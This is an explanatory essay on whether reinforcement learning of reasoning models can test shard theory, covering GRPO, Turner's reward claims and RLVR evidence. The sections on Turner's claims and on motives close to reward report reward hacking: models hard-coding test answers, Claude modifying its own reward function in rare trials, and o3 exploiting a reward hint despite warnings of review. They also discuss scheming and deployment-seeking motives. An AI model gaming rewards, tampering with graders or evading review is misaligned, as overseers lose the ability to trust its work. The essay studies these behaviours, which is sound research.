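# How reasoning-model reinforcement learning differs from human value learning, and whether it can test shard theory

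## How people and reasoning models learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, a reward signal scores the outcome, and an update makes whatever led to a high-scoring outcome more likely next time. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea to explain how animals and people acquire habits and preferences, and engineers use it to train software. Since 2024, AI laboratories have applied it on a large scale to language models, which are programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The resulting reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer or act.

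Shard theory is the hypothesis that people acquire their values over a lifetime of experience, because each reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. The theory is also meant to apply beyond people. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, host Daniel Filan introduced Quintin Pope, one of the theory's two main authors, as a researcher who focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. If they have enough in common, the behaviour of reasoning models is evidence about the theory.

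### What shard theory claims

In September 2022, Pope and Alex Turner published a forum post titled *The shard theory of human values*. By "values" they mean influences on a person's decisions that particular contexts activate, which philosophers would more often call desires. Someone who believes that charity is good but never gives does not value charity in this sense. A shard is a set of these influences formed by similar past rewards.

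CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of the post, gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward centre. This triggers credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens or weakens. In this case, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences their decisions whenever they see or think about friends.

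Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out largely random at the local level. Genes lay down the large-scale wiring and leave the fine connections to learning. Their supporting argument is that a concept such as death forms at no predictable location in the brain, so the genome has no address at which to attach a fear of it.
- The brain does self-supervised learning. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, then corrects itself against what happens. This builds a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, and needs no reward.
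- The brain does reinforcement learning. Hard-coded circuits in the brainstem and midbrain emit reward in response to simple events such as sugar on the tongue, and reward makes the preceding thoughts more likely to recur in similar contexts.

"Context" in the last assumption means mental context, the signals that reach a circuit from the rest of the brain. A remembered or imagined juice pouch can therefore activate a circuit, just as a visible one can.

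### The baby and the juice pouch

The post's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. At first the baby's cortex contributes little except noise, and juice reaches the mouth through reflexes, accident or a helpful parent. The sugar activates the reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens whatever was active in the brain shortly before, such as the activity involved in seeing a pouch straight ahead and reaching for it. After a few repetitions, the baby learns a crude rule to grab a pouch and drink when it is in the middle of the visual field. The rule works much like a reflex and does nothing when the pouch is somewhere else.

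One day the pouch is off to the side. The baby happens to turn, which brings the pouch into the middle of its visual field and triggers the old rule for grabbing it. This time the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. Predictive learning has meanwhile taught the baby that objects persist out of sight, so it can think "juice behind me" with no pouch in view, and crawling towards the juice can earn reward too. Each new behaviour attaches to an older one because the new movement led to a drink by triggering the older behaviour.

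Planning develops last. Once the child can imagine the results of several actions before taking any, the juice-shard begins to influence which plan the child chooses. Pope and Turner say that the shard "bids" for plans that contain juice, meaning that a circuit fires in the way that used to make juice-yielding plans more likely. Other shards bid at the same time, and one that grew out of parental approval may bid against snatching a sibling's pouch. Pope and Turner do not mean that shards are separate minds, and they guess that even advanced shards share one world model.

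Although reward produced the juice-shard, the shard supports plans that lead to juice, not reward as such. Credit assignment can only strengthen circuits that are active when the reward arrives. A baby has no concept of its own reward system, so those circuits represent pouches, reaching and sweetness. Later, when the child compares plans, the shard responds to what each plan contains according to the world model. It does not support a plan to stimulate the reward circuits directly, with a drug or an electrode, because that plan contains no juice. Turner has since made corrections to this argument.

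David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview from within the same research programme, applies the point to adults. Most people know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuitry, and most avoid it. Udell attributes this to their existing shards, which steer them away from an experience that would build a powerful new shard at the expense of everything else they care about. The example fits shard theory but does not distinguish it from more ordinary accounts of prudence, since a person who fears illness, arrest or poverty would also avoid heroin.

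Udell is more explicit than the original post about how credit assignment might work. In his example, a baby gets a lollipop onto its tongue, and the reward circuitry reinforces every computation from the last 30 seconds except those already running just before then. This rule is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. It is imprecise, so it also strengthens many irrelevant computations, such as the one behind a random leg twitch. But twitches come before good and bad outcomes about equally often, so they gain nothing in the long run, while computations that reliably bring sugar closer are strengthened every time. Udell therefore expects a young learner to pick up many values at once, roughly one for each feature of the world that the learner can represent and that helped bring about the reward.

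Pope and Turner did not try to explain the values that people acquire by imitation or from their culture. They started with simple, concrete wants and left abstract ones, such as moral principles, for later work. They also did not draw conclusions about how to make AI systems safe. For a theory of human values, leaving out imitation is the most serious of these omissions, because children copy other people from a very early age, and much of what guides an adult's long-term plans comes from seeing and hearing other people.

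### Disputes over the human half

The first assumption closely resembles a hypothesis that Steven Byrnes (revised 2026) sets out in much more detail in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Byrnes proposes that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, produces nothing useful until it has learned to. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth and steer the rest. He distinguishes this from a blank slate because the learning parts have innate learning rules, large-scale wiring plans and settings such as learning rates, and the steering parts contain whole inborn behaviours. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

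Byrnes's evidence is indirect. The adult cerebellum holds some 50 billion granule cells, a tiny type of neuron, and he argues that a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each one's connections. He also cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movement at birth and takes over slowly during the first year. But he warns that data on infants are easy to misread. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues.

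Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay on AI alignment, endorses the same division between a part that learns and a part that steers. Neuroscientists have not settled the question, and Byrnes thinks most of them have never posed it in this form. He says connectionist modellers such as Randall O'Reilly agree with him, while evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker disagree. He also counts among his opponents people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that infants are born with a cortex that already contains useful behaviours because of evolution. If his opponents are right, a human infant starts out more like a reasoning model than shard theory supposes.

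Critics also use behaviour genetics to argue against the theory. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation across a population that is associated with genetic variation, from 0 to 1. Polderman and colleagues (2015) pooled twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. For political values it is about 0.4. For many traits, the home that siblings share accounts for very little of the variation. The heritability of intelligence rises from roughly 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. A theory in which genes supply a few crude rewards and everything else is learned from experience would seem to predict a fall.

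Shard theory's proponents reply that the critics misread the first assumption, which concerns local wiring. Genes can still alter which events trigger reward and how strongly, how fast different brain regions learn, and when a drive such as sexual desire switches on. Two people with similar reward circuitry would then drift towards similar ways of life over years, which could explain why heritability rises with age. The reply is logically sound, because heritability describes variation between people, not the mechanism that produces it. Skill at mathematics is probably heritable, for example, yet nobody thinks that evolution hard-coded algebra. But the reply relies heavily on inherited differences in reward, and no one can yet describe a reward circuit that would predispose someone to, say, authoritarian politics. The proponents also say that the mechanism in the juice story does not strictly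 need the first assumption, although they would trust their analysis less without it.

Some observations challenge shard theory more directly. Salt-deprived rats are drawn to cues for extremely salty water. Pregnancy hormones prepare a mother to groom and tend her young at once, even though she has never done so before and no reward has strengthened the behaviour. Proponents of shard theory have conceded that accounts with more hard-wiring predict both findings better. Udell notes that adults get better at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new reward or punishment, yet the primitive circuits that assign credit should have no access to this improved understanding. He allows that such puzzles could falsify the theory.

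Readers with a background in psychology object more broadly that conditioning, in which reward strengthens a response, is only one of several forms of learning. It can happen without any conscious concept of what is rewarded, and deliberate thought can override its results. The juice story could still be right about how some desires form, but the theory's picture of people is contested, so an apparent difference between people and reasoning models may sometimes reflect an error in that picture.

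### How developers train a reasoning model

A reasoning model's training begins without reward. In pretraining, a network with random initial weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting network, called the base model, can plausibly continue a proof, a quarrel or a recipe because its training text contained many of each. The behaviours, concepts and dispositions it carries into reinforcement learning are its imitation prior.

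The next stage of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or software with unit tests. The model attempts each task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The program typically gives a rollout a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not. The model generates its own reasoning, which no person grades, and training makes the reasoning in successful rollouts more probable.

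Other stages reward qualities that no program can verify, chiefly helpfulness and safety. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model on the reward model's scores. Laboratories mix and order the stages differently, and many publish little about it. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a full sequence for its R1 model in January 2025. It first trained a base model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, then ran RLVR, then trained on a selection of good outputs and other material. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable tasks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Because several stages shaped the model's behaviour, an observer who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell which stage produced a given habit.

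### From a score to a change in the model

A score of 1 or 0 does not yet say how far the model should change. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this step. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) credits it to the DeepSeekMath paper by Shao and colleagues (2024), and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving the reasoning of language models. Earlier methods trained an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect on each task. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

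Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards of all rollouts in the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation this way, dividing by the full group size of 8. Software that divides by 7 instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.

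The same arithmetic gives the advantages for other success rates.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

When all 8 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero; *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its description of the method. The advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens when all 8 succeed. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all 8 about 92 per cent of the time, so most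 groups of rollouts on that problem give no training signal. RLVR can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally, much as the baby needed a first accidental sip.

The table also shows that a lone success among seven failures gets a much larger push than each success in an evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this side effect to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

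*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that standard GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake in a correct rollout and later corrects it, the mistake and the correction both get +1.73. Averaging across rollouts reduces this problem. A stock phrase that appears in all 8 rollouts gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which cancel if the rollouts are about equally long. Udell's example of the twitching baby relies on the same averaging, because behavior that accompanies success and failure alike gets no net reinforcement over time. Some developers instead score each reasoning step, so that a token receives credit only for the steps that come after it.

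Two methods limit how far training moves the model. The first, clipping, compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the rollout. With the common limit of 20 per cent, a token in a successful rollout gets no further reinforcement from that batch once its probability reaches 1.2 times its original value. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training. The penalty would keep the trained model close to its imitation prior, but according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, many implementations set it to zero.

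### The two processes side by side

People and reasoning models share a core learning step, in which reward crudely strengthens the computations that came before it, but the circumstances around that step differ. In the table below, an episode is a stretch of interaction that starts from a set state, ends with a reward and is then reset.

| | A person, according to shard theory | A reasoning model | Name of the gap |
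|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first reward | A largely random cortex; prediction and reward shape it together from the start | A base model with concepts and habits from human text | The imitation prior |
| Form of experience | One continuous life, in which actions change what comes next | Separate episodes on tasks that developers chose in advance | Episodic fixed tasks |
| Later life | Lasting changes for as long as the person lives | Weights that stay fixed once training ends | No learning after training |
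| What earns reward | Bodily and social events, such as sweetness or a friend's smile | Mostly correct answers and working code | Rewards mostly for maths and code |

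## Choosing a shard-theory claim and saying what would count against it

No single experiment can show whether reasoning models support shard theory, because the theory consists of several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a forum post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the theory as "a bag of related claims" and advises readers to judge each one separately.

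The choice of claim matters because a difference between people and reasoning models can invalidate a test of one claim but not of another. For instance, a reasoning model's weights stay fixed after training, so researchers can't use it to study how values shift over decades of adult life. They can still test whether the trained model pursues its task or its reward, because all the learning relevant to that question happened during training.

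### Nine theses

In December 2022, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan summarized shard theory in nine theses. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion from 2026, opens with his list.

| Thesis, in paraphrase | Could training runs test it? |
|---|---|
| An agent is well described as a set of context-activated influences on its decisions | Yes |
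| Those influences mostly concern things in the agent's world model, not raw sensations or reward | Yes |
| Active shards bid for plans in a way that past reward has shaped | Only with a way to read plans inside the network |
| The reward function describes poorly what the agent pursues | Yes, together with the thesis about things in the world model |
| The shards that behave most like agents will take control | Only with an agreed way to identify shards inside a network |
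| Values depend heavily on the path of learning, and little on the network's architecture | Yes |
| Developers can reliably shape final values by changing the reward schedule | Yes |
| "Goal misgeneralization" is not a problem for AI alignment | No |
| Shard theory is a good model of how people form values | No, this needs evidence about people |

Goal misgeneralization happens when a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a video-game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Shard theorists accept that this happens but doubt that alignment researchers should treat it as a separate problem, which is a judgement about research strategy.

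### What the testable theses require

Testing for context-activated influences requires a learner trained in several kinds of situation with different reward histories, and a record of those histories. Without the record, the thesis fits almost any result, since nearly every trained network behaves differently in different contexts. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* raises a related difficulty about policy-gradient learners, whose training, like GRPO, uses reward to adjust the probability of their actions directly. The post defines a shard as a set of computations that helped to bring about reward in the past. A useless action that credit assignment strengthens by accident, like the baby's leg twitch, may influence the learner for a while without belonging to any shard. The definition then predicts only that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely after the next update, which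 the post calls "somewhat tautological". A more demanding test would use the reward record alone to predict which of several trained behaviours will appear in a new situation, with a measure of similarity between situations fixed beforehand.

To find out whether a learner values things in the world or reward itself, an experimenter needs a situation where pursuing one does not also achieve the other. Ordinary training seldom provides this. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of an agent that receives reward only when it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object. Training then selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things, so the experimenter cannot tell from a high score which of these the agent pursues. The learner must also be able to represent both reward and the rewarded thing, because otherwise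 it cannot choose between them.

Path dependence is a claim about differences between runs, so an experimenter cannot test it with a single finished model. At a minimum, the experimenter has to train two copies of the same starting network on the same tasks in different orders, then compare what the copies pursue as well as how well they score. A weak form of the thesis is certainly true, because a simple learner that always repeats the best action it has found will stay on the first rewarded route it discovers, even if a better one exists. Chan's thesis is the stronger claim that almost all current methods will produce large differences in values. The environment also matters, because when developers fix the tasks in advance, a learner's early habits cannot lead it into different later experiences, as a person's can.

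The reward schedule is the plan of which outcomes earn reward and when. To test whether it shapes values, researchers need to control the rewards, compare several runs that differ only in those rewards, and write a forecast before training. Few people doubt that a different schedule produces a somewhat different model. The dispute is over whether the schedule shapes values reliably, because shard theorists hope to choose a set of values and then design a schedule that produces them. The rewards must also concern something a learner could value. Two runs with different proportions of algebra and geometry may produce different skills, but comparing them is a poor test of whether the schedule shapes values.

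### Turner's claims and predictions about reward

The claim that agents do not pursue reward has attracted the most argument, and it is the only one of the four for which a founder of the theory has explicitly published what would count against it. *Reward is not the optimization target* applies the same reasoning as the juice story to a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. If the robot later learns that a button produces the reward, it has no motive to seize the button, because past rewards strengthened its thoughts about trash rather than about reward. Turner adds that if the robot had worked in a blue room, nobody would expect it to pursue blue walls.

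One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that pursue it. Turner answers that evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce animals that care about spreading genes. This example shows that selection need not produce reward-seekers, but not that they are unlikely. Turner also limits the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no built-in planning with a model of the environment. Critics reply that a network trained by such a method may still learn to plan internally.

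In December 2025 Turner, who publishes online as TurnTrout, responded to the many readers who thought that reasoning models had refuted his essay because the models often earned reward by cheating. He argued that the common term "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. Reward optimization means trying to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Specification gaming means earning reward through an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. In his view, people have observed almost entirely specification gaming in language models, while his essay was about reward optimization. He had made the same point in a forum comment about a study of reasoning models, writing that the AI optimizes for something like passing the tests.

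He then separated three claims in the essay:

- Reward is not the optimization target by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal.

Only the claim about trained systems is a forecast, so it is the only one an experiment can contradict. Turner cites as evidence *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic study in which researchers gradually nudged the language model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. He reports that Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02 per cent. He also points out that the study covers only tampering. Nobody has comparable data on whether models choose ordinary actions because they maximise reward.

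Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication that describes a trained system with these properties:

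- Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning. Developers neither instructed the system to maximise reward nor trained it on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with the reward function, manipulating stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task does not count.

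Pretraining text contains many stories about AI systems that scheme for reward, and a model might be acting out that stereotype. For a further prediction about the cause, Turner therefore asks for a result that meets all the conditions above and also rules this explanation out. Researchers could do so by replicating the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, or by removing the stereotype with a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable and finding that the behaviour persists. A credible analysis could instead trace the behaviour to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

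These criteria are unusually clear for this literature, but the two possible outcomes would not be equally strong evidence. The questions resolve to "no" if nobody finds such a system, and also if nobody looks, so a "no" supports the theory only as far as people have run suitable experiments. A "yes" on the choice test alone would refute Turner's forecast but count less against shard theory's account of learning, which allows reward to strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. A "yes" that also excluded pretraining text would be much harder for that account to explain.

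Some cases will be hard to classify. Readers of the restatement discussed one in which a model, told to minimise a program's running time, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This looks like tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, and like specification gaming if the timer is only an input to it. People are also an awkward comparison. In a footnote to the 2022 essay, Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is close to what the brain uses as reward, people partly fail the test he sets for machines, though he says he does not know how pleasure and reward are related.

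### Motives close to reward

A model could also pass Turner's test and still have a motive that shard theorists would not expect. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take a wider family of motives equally seriously. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or something close to it in the chain of causes that determines which patterns of thought survive training and shape the deployed model's behaviour. One kind pursues high reward over the whole episode, another pursues a high return on each action, and a third aims to be selected and deployed by developers, even if that means giving up reward now.

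The return on an action at time t is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. In RLVR, the only reward usually comes at the end of the episode. When it does and γ is 1, the return for every action is that final reward. A model whose goal is a high return on each action then behaves just like one whose goal is a high reward for the episode, so their behaviour in training doesn't show which goal they have.

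Offering a model a choice between reward and completing the task could expose one that wants reward for the episode, because it would take the reward. A model that wants to be deployed might turn the reward down, since developers could withdraw it if they saw it cheat. Turner's question would then resolve to "no" even though the model was pursuing something closely tied to reward and cared little about the task.

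Redwood Research considers such motives plausible because they are simple and useful on every task, so rewards from many different tasks can all strengthen them. The 2022 essay had already acknowledged that training on mazes and on sonnets might both reinforce thinking about reward, while each reinforces its own task-specific skills only narrowly. But it added that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Redwood Research also thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, and it does not count narrow habits, such as hard-coding answers to faulty tests, as fitness-seeking. Those habits are closer to what shard theory describes.

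Two related posts explain why ordinary training data cannot show which motives a model has. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) observes that the rival hypotheses about what AI systems will want are all justified in the same way, by arguing that the motive would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* sorts the candidates into fitness-seekers, schemers who play along to gain power for some long-term goal, and "kludges", collections of narrower aims that together earn high reward. Shard theory predicts something like a kludge, but the best-adapted versions of all three would behave the same way in training.

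Experiments on OpenAI's o3 show how hard the distinction is to draw in practice. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026), researchers asked the model for a number and included a hint in the prompt that odd numbers would earn reward, contrary to the instruction. A copy saved late in capability training followed the hint more often than either an earlier copy or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that a human would review its reasoning. The model did not exploit the same field when it had a negative label, such as cost or loss, instead of reward.

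This is close to what Turner predicted would not happen, but it does not meet his criteria, because the experiment used a single toy task rather than a diverse set, and writing an odd number does not tamper with the reward signal. The experimenters also could not tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that only a model close to a pure seeker of episode reward would reveal itself for so little gain. One of the post's authors disagreed, because the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the exploit.

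### Judging the theory from written reasoning

When Chan wrote his list, people could discuss the theses only in the abstract. Newer models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which gives an imperfect view of how they reach decisions. The 2026 forum discussion opened with the question of whether this should change anyone's opinion of the theory.

In the most detailed reply, the writer argues that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, because they don't maximise any single quantity or treat reward as their target, but calls it "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to future systems. A more intelligent model might form an accurate concept of reward itself, while a simpler one represents only the things that usually accompany reward. With more reflection, the model might also resolve the competition among its shards and maximise whichever goal won. The writer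 expects both changes by default and considers the theory a better account of animals than of adult humans.

Another participant had long expected one or a few agent-like shards to eventually take over. They considered this a criticism of shard theory until they noticed that Chan lists it among the theory's own claims. If the theory allows both a lasting mixture of shards and a takeover by one of them, neither outcome can count against it until its proponents say when to expect each. The discussion in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* relies on general impressions of the models and does not test the theses one by one.

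A model's written reasoning would be hard to interpret in such a test. Turner lists four readings of a model's statement that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from pretraining text in which AI systems talk this way, seeking reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for its own sake. Only the last reading contradicts his claim. Changing a model's beliefs about its grader provides stronger evidence than reading its words. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used that method to show that o3 became more responsive to the grader's preferences during training, though the paper's definition of reward-seeking does not separate reward as a means from reward as an end.

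### When a gap undermines a test

All these disputes involve evidence that fits more than one explanation. A difference between people and reasoning models undermines a test when it makes the result about as likely under a rival explanation as under the theory. This is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the earlier odds of the theory against the rival by this ratio gives the new odds.

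The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an experimenter offers a trained model a choice between its task and extra reward, and under shard theory the probability that it chooses the task is 0.9. The rival explanation is that the model learned to prefer finishing tasks before it received any reward, from human text. If nothing in the experiment rules this out, the probability of the same choice under the rival explanation might be 0.8. If the starting model lacked the preference, that probability might fall to 0.3. The table assumes that these are the only two explanations and that they are equally likely at the start.

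| Invented example | Gap left open | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the task if the theory is true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of choosing the task if the rival is true | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood ratio if the model chooses the task | 1.1 | 3 |
| Probability of the theory afterwards | 53% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio if the model chooses the reward | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the theory afterwards | 33% | 12.5% |

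With the gap open, the expected result barely changes the odds on the theory, but the unexpected result still halves them. A test that can provide almost no support for the theory can therefore still provide some evidence against it. The open-gap ratio for the expected result is 1.125 before rounding, so it would take ten independent results of that kind to outweigh one result with a ratio of 3. Repeated runs from the same base model are not independent, because they share the same alternative explanation.

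The ratio depends on which rival hypothesis the experimenter is testing against. Claude's 8 cases of tampering in 33,000 trials are strong evidence against the idea that any model trained by reinforcement learning will tamper with its reward signal when it can, but weak evidence against the idea that Claude valued reward and either seldom thought of tampering or had learned from other training to avoid it, since that would also produce very few cases.

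The strength of the imitation prior as a rival explanation also depends on the thesis. It is a serious rival when a single model behaves differently in different contexts, because human text contains people who behave differently at work, at home and in court. It is much weaker in a test of path dependence. Two runs that begin from the same base model have the same imitation prior, so pretraining alone cannot explain why they end up with different values.

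## Measuring how much behaviour comes from pretraining

The imitation prior is a serious rival explanation only if much of a reasoning model's behaviour after reinforcement learning comes from pretraining. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing models before and after RLVR, by replacing the reward with noise, and by pretraining small models on text whose contents they know exactly. Almost all of this work measures how well models solve maths and programming problems, so it provides a good deal of evidence about where abilities come from but much less about values.

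### Why reward needs an initial success

Because a group of failed rollouts gives no training signal, RLVR cannot reinforce a solution until the model has found it at least once. Researchers call the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that all k attempts fail.

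| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 8 attempts | 256 attempts | 4,096 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 34% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 0.4% |

Training may return to a problem several times. With groups of 8 rollouts, a problem with p = 0.01 produces a success about once in 13 visits, and each success makes the next one more likely. At p = 0.000001, a success would take about 125,000 visits on average, so in practice training never rewards that solution.

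This limit applies to each update, not to training as a whole, because p can change during training. A model that learns to solve easier problems reliably may reuse some of the steps on a harder one and begin to solve it occasionally. The baby in the juice story progresses similarly, since turning around puts the pouch where the baby can use its older grabbing habit. Researchers disagree about how often RLVR produces this kind of progress.

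### Comparing models before and after RLVR

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family with the same models after RLVR. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every maths benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared during training in one run, where the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

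A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school maths problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

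Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. As further evidence, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The base model assigned the trained model's reasoning about as much probability as the more typical part of its own output, though this check covered only two competition problems. They also acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. Saying that a solution is "already in the base model" therefore means little without stating the number of attempts.

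Developers trained a Qwen base model to reproduce reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The model then solved more problems than before, however many attempts it was allowed. The network could therefore learn more than RLVR had taught it, and the ceiling in these experiments came from learning only from the model's own attempts.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question, because total scores can hide which problems a model gains and loses. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. On maths they allowed thousands of attempts per question. Their main test case was ProRL, an unusually long RLVR run on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The later of its two versions still solved 2,388 of the questions the starting model had solved, lost 175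 and gained 48. All eight trained models in the comparison lost more questions than they gained.

Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, about 37 per cent of samples of 4,096 attempts will contain no success. But chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so it doesn't explain a split of 48 against 175 well.

ProRL also complicates the comparison because it didn't start from a base model. It started from a small Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through RLVR. Some of what Wu and colleagues count as inherited may therefore come from reinforcement learning in another network. The same is true of any reasoning model whose developers used distillation before reinforcement learning.

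These counts are also a poor measure of reliability, which RLVR changes most. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model succeeded on 12 per cent of single attempts and the ProRL model on 96 per cent. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved 100 per cent of the puzzles.

### Which decisions training changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined the improvement from reinforcement learning token by token. They trained a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights using GRPO, which raised single-attempt success from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 problems from a US maths competition. The researchers then had the base and trained models write solutions together. At each step, both models processed the text so far. If their most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model supplied the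 token.

The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, yet the joint solutions were correct 18.4 per cent of the time, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from training (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 109 per cent). Every joint solution began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no further help, recovered 35 per cent of the gain, so the trained model's later choices contributed more than the opening did.

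The later choices are hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution and the base model about 0.3 times, which suggests that RLVR taught the trained model to stop and check. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places in the base model's output, its success rate fell to 4.5 per cent. In a sample of joint solutions to problems the base model had never solved in 16 attempts, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

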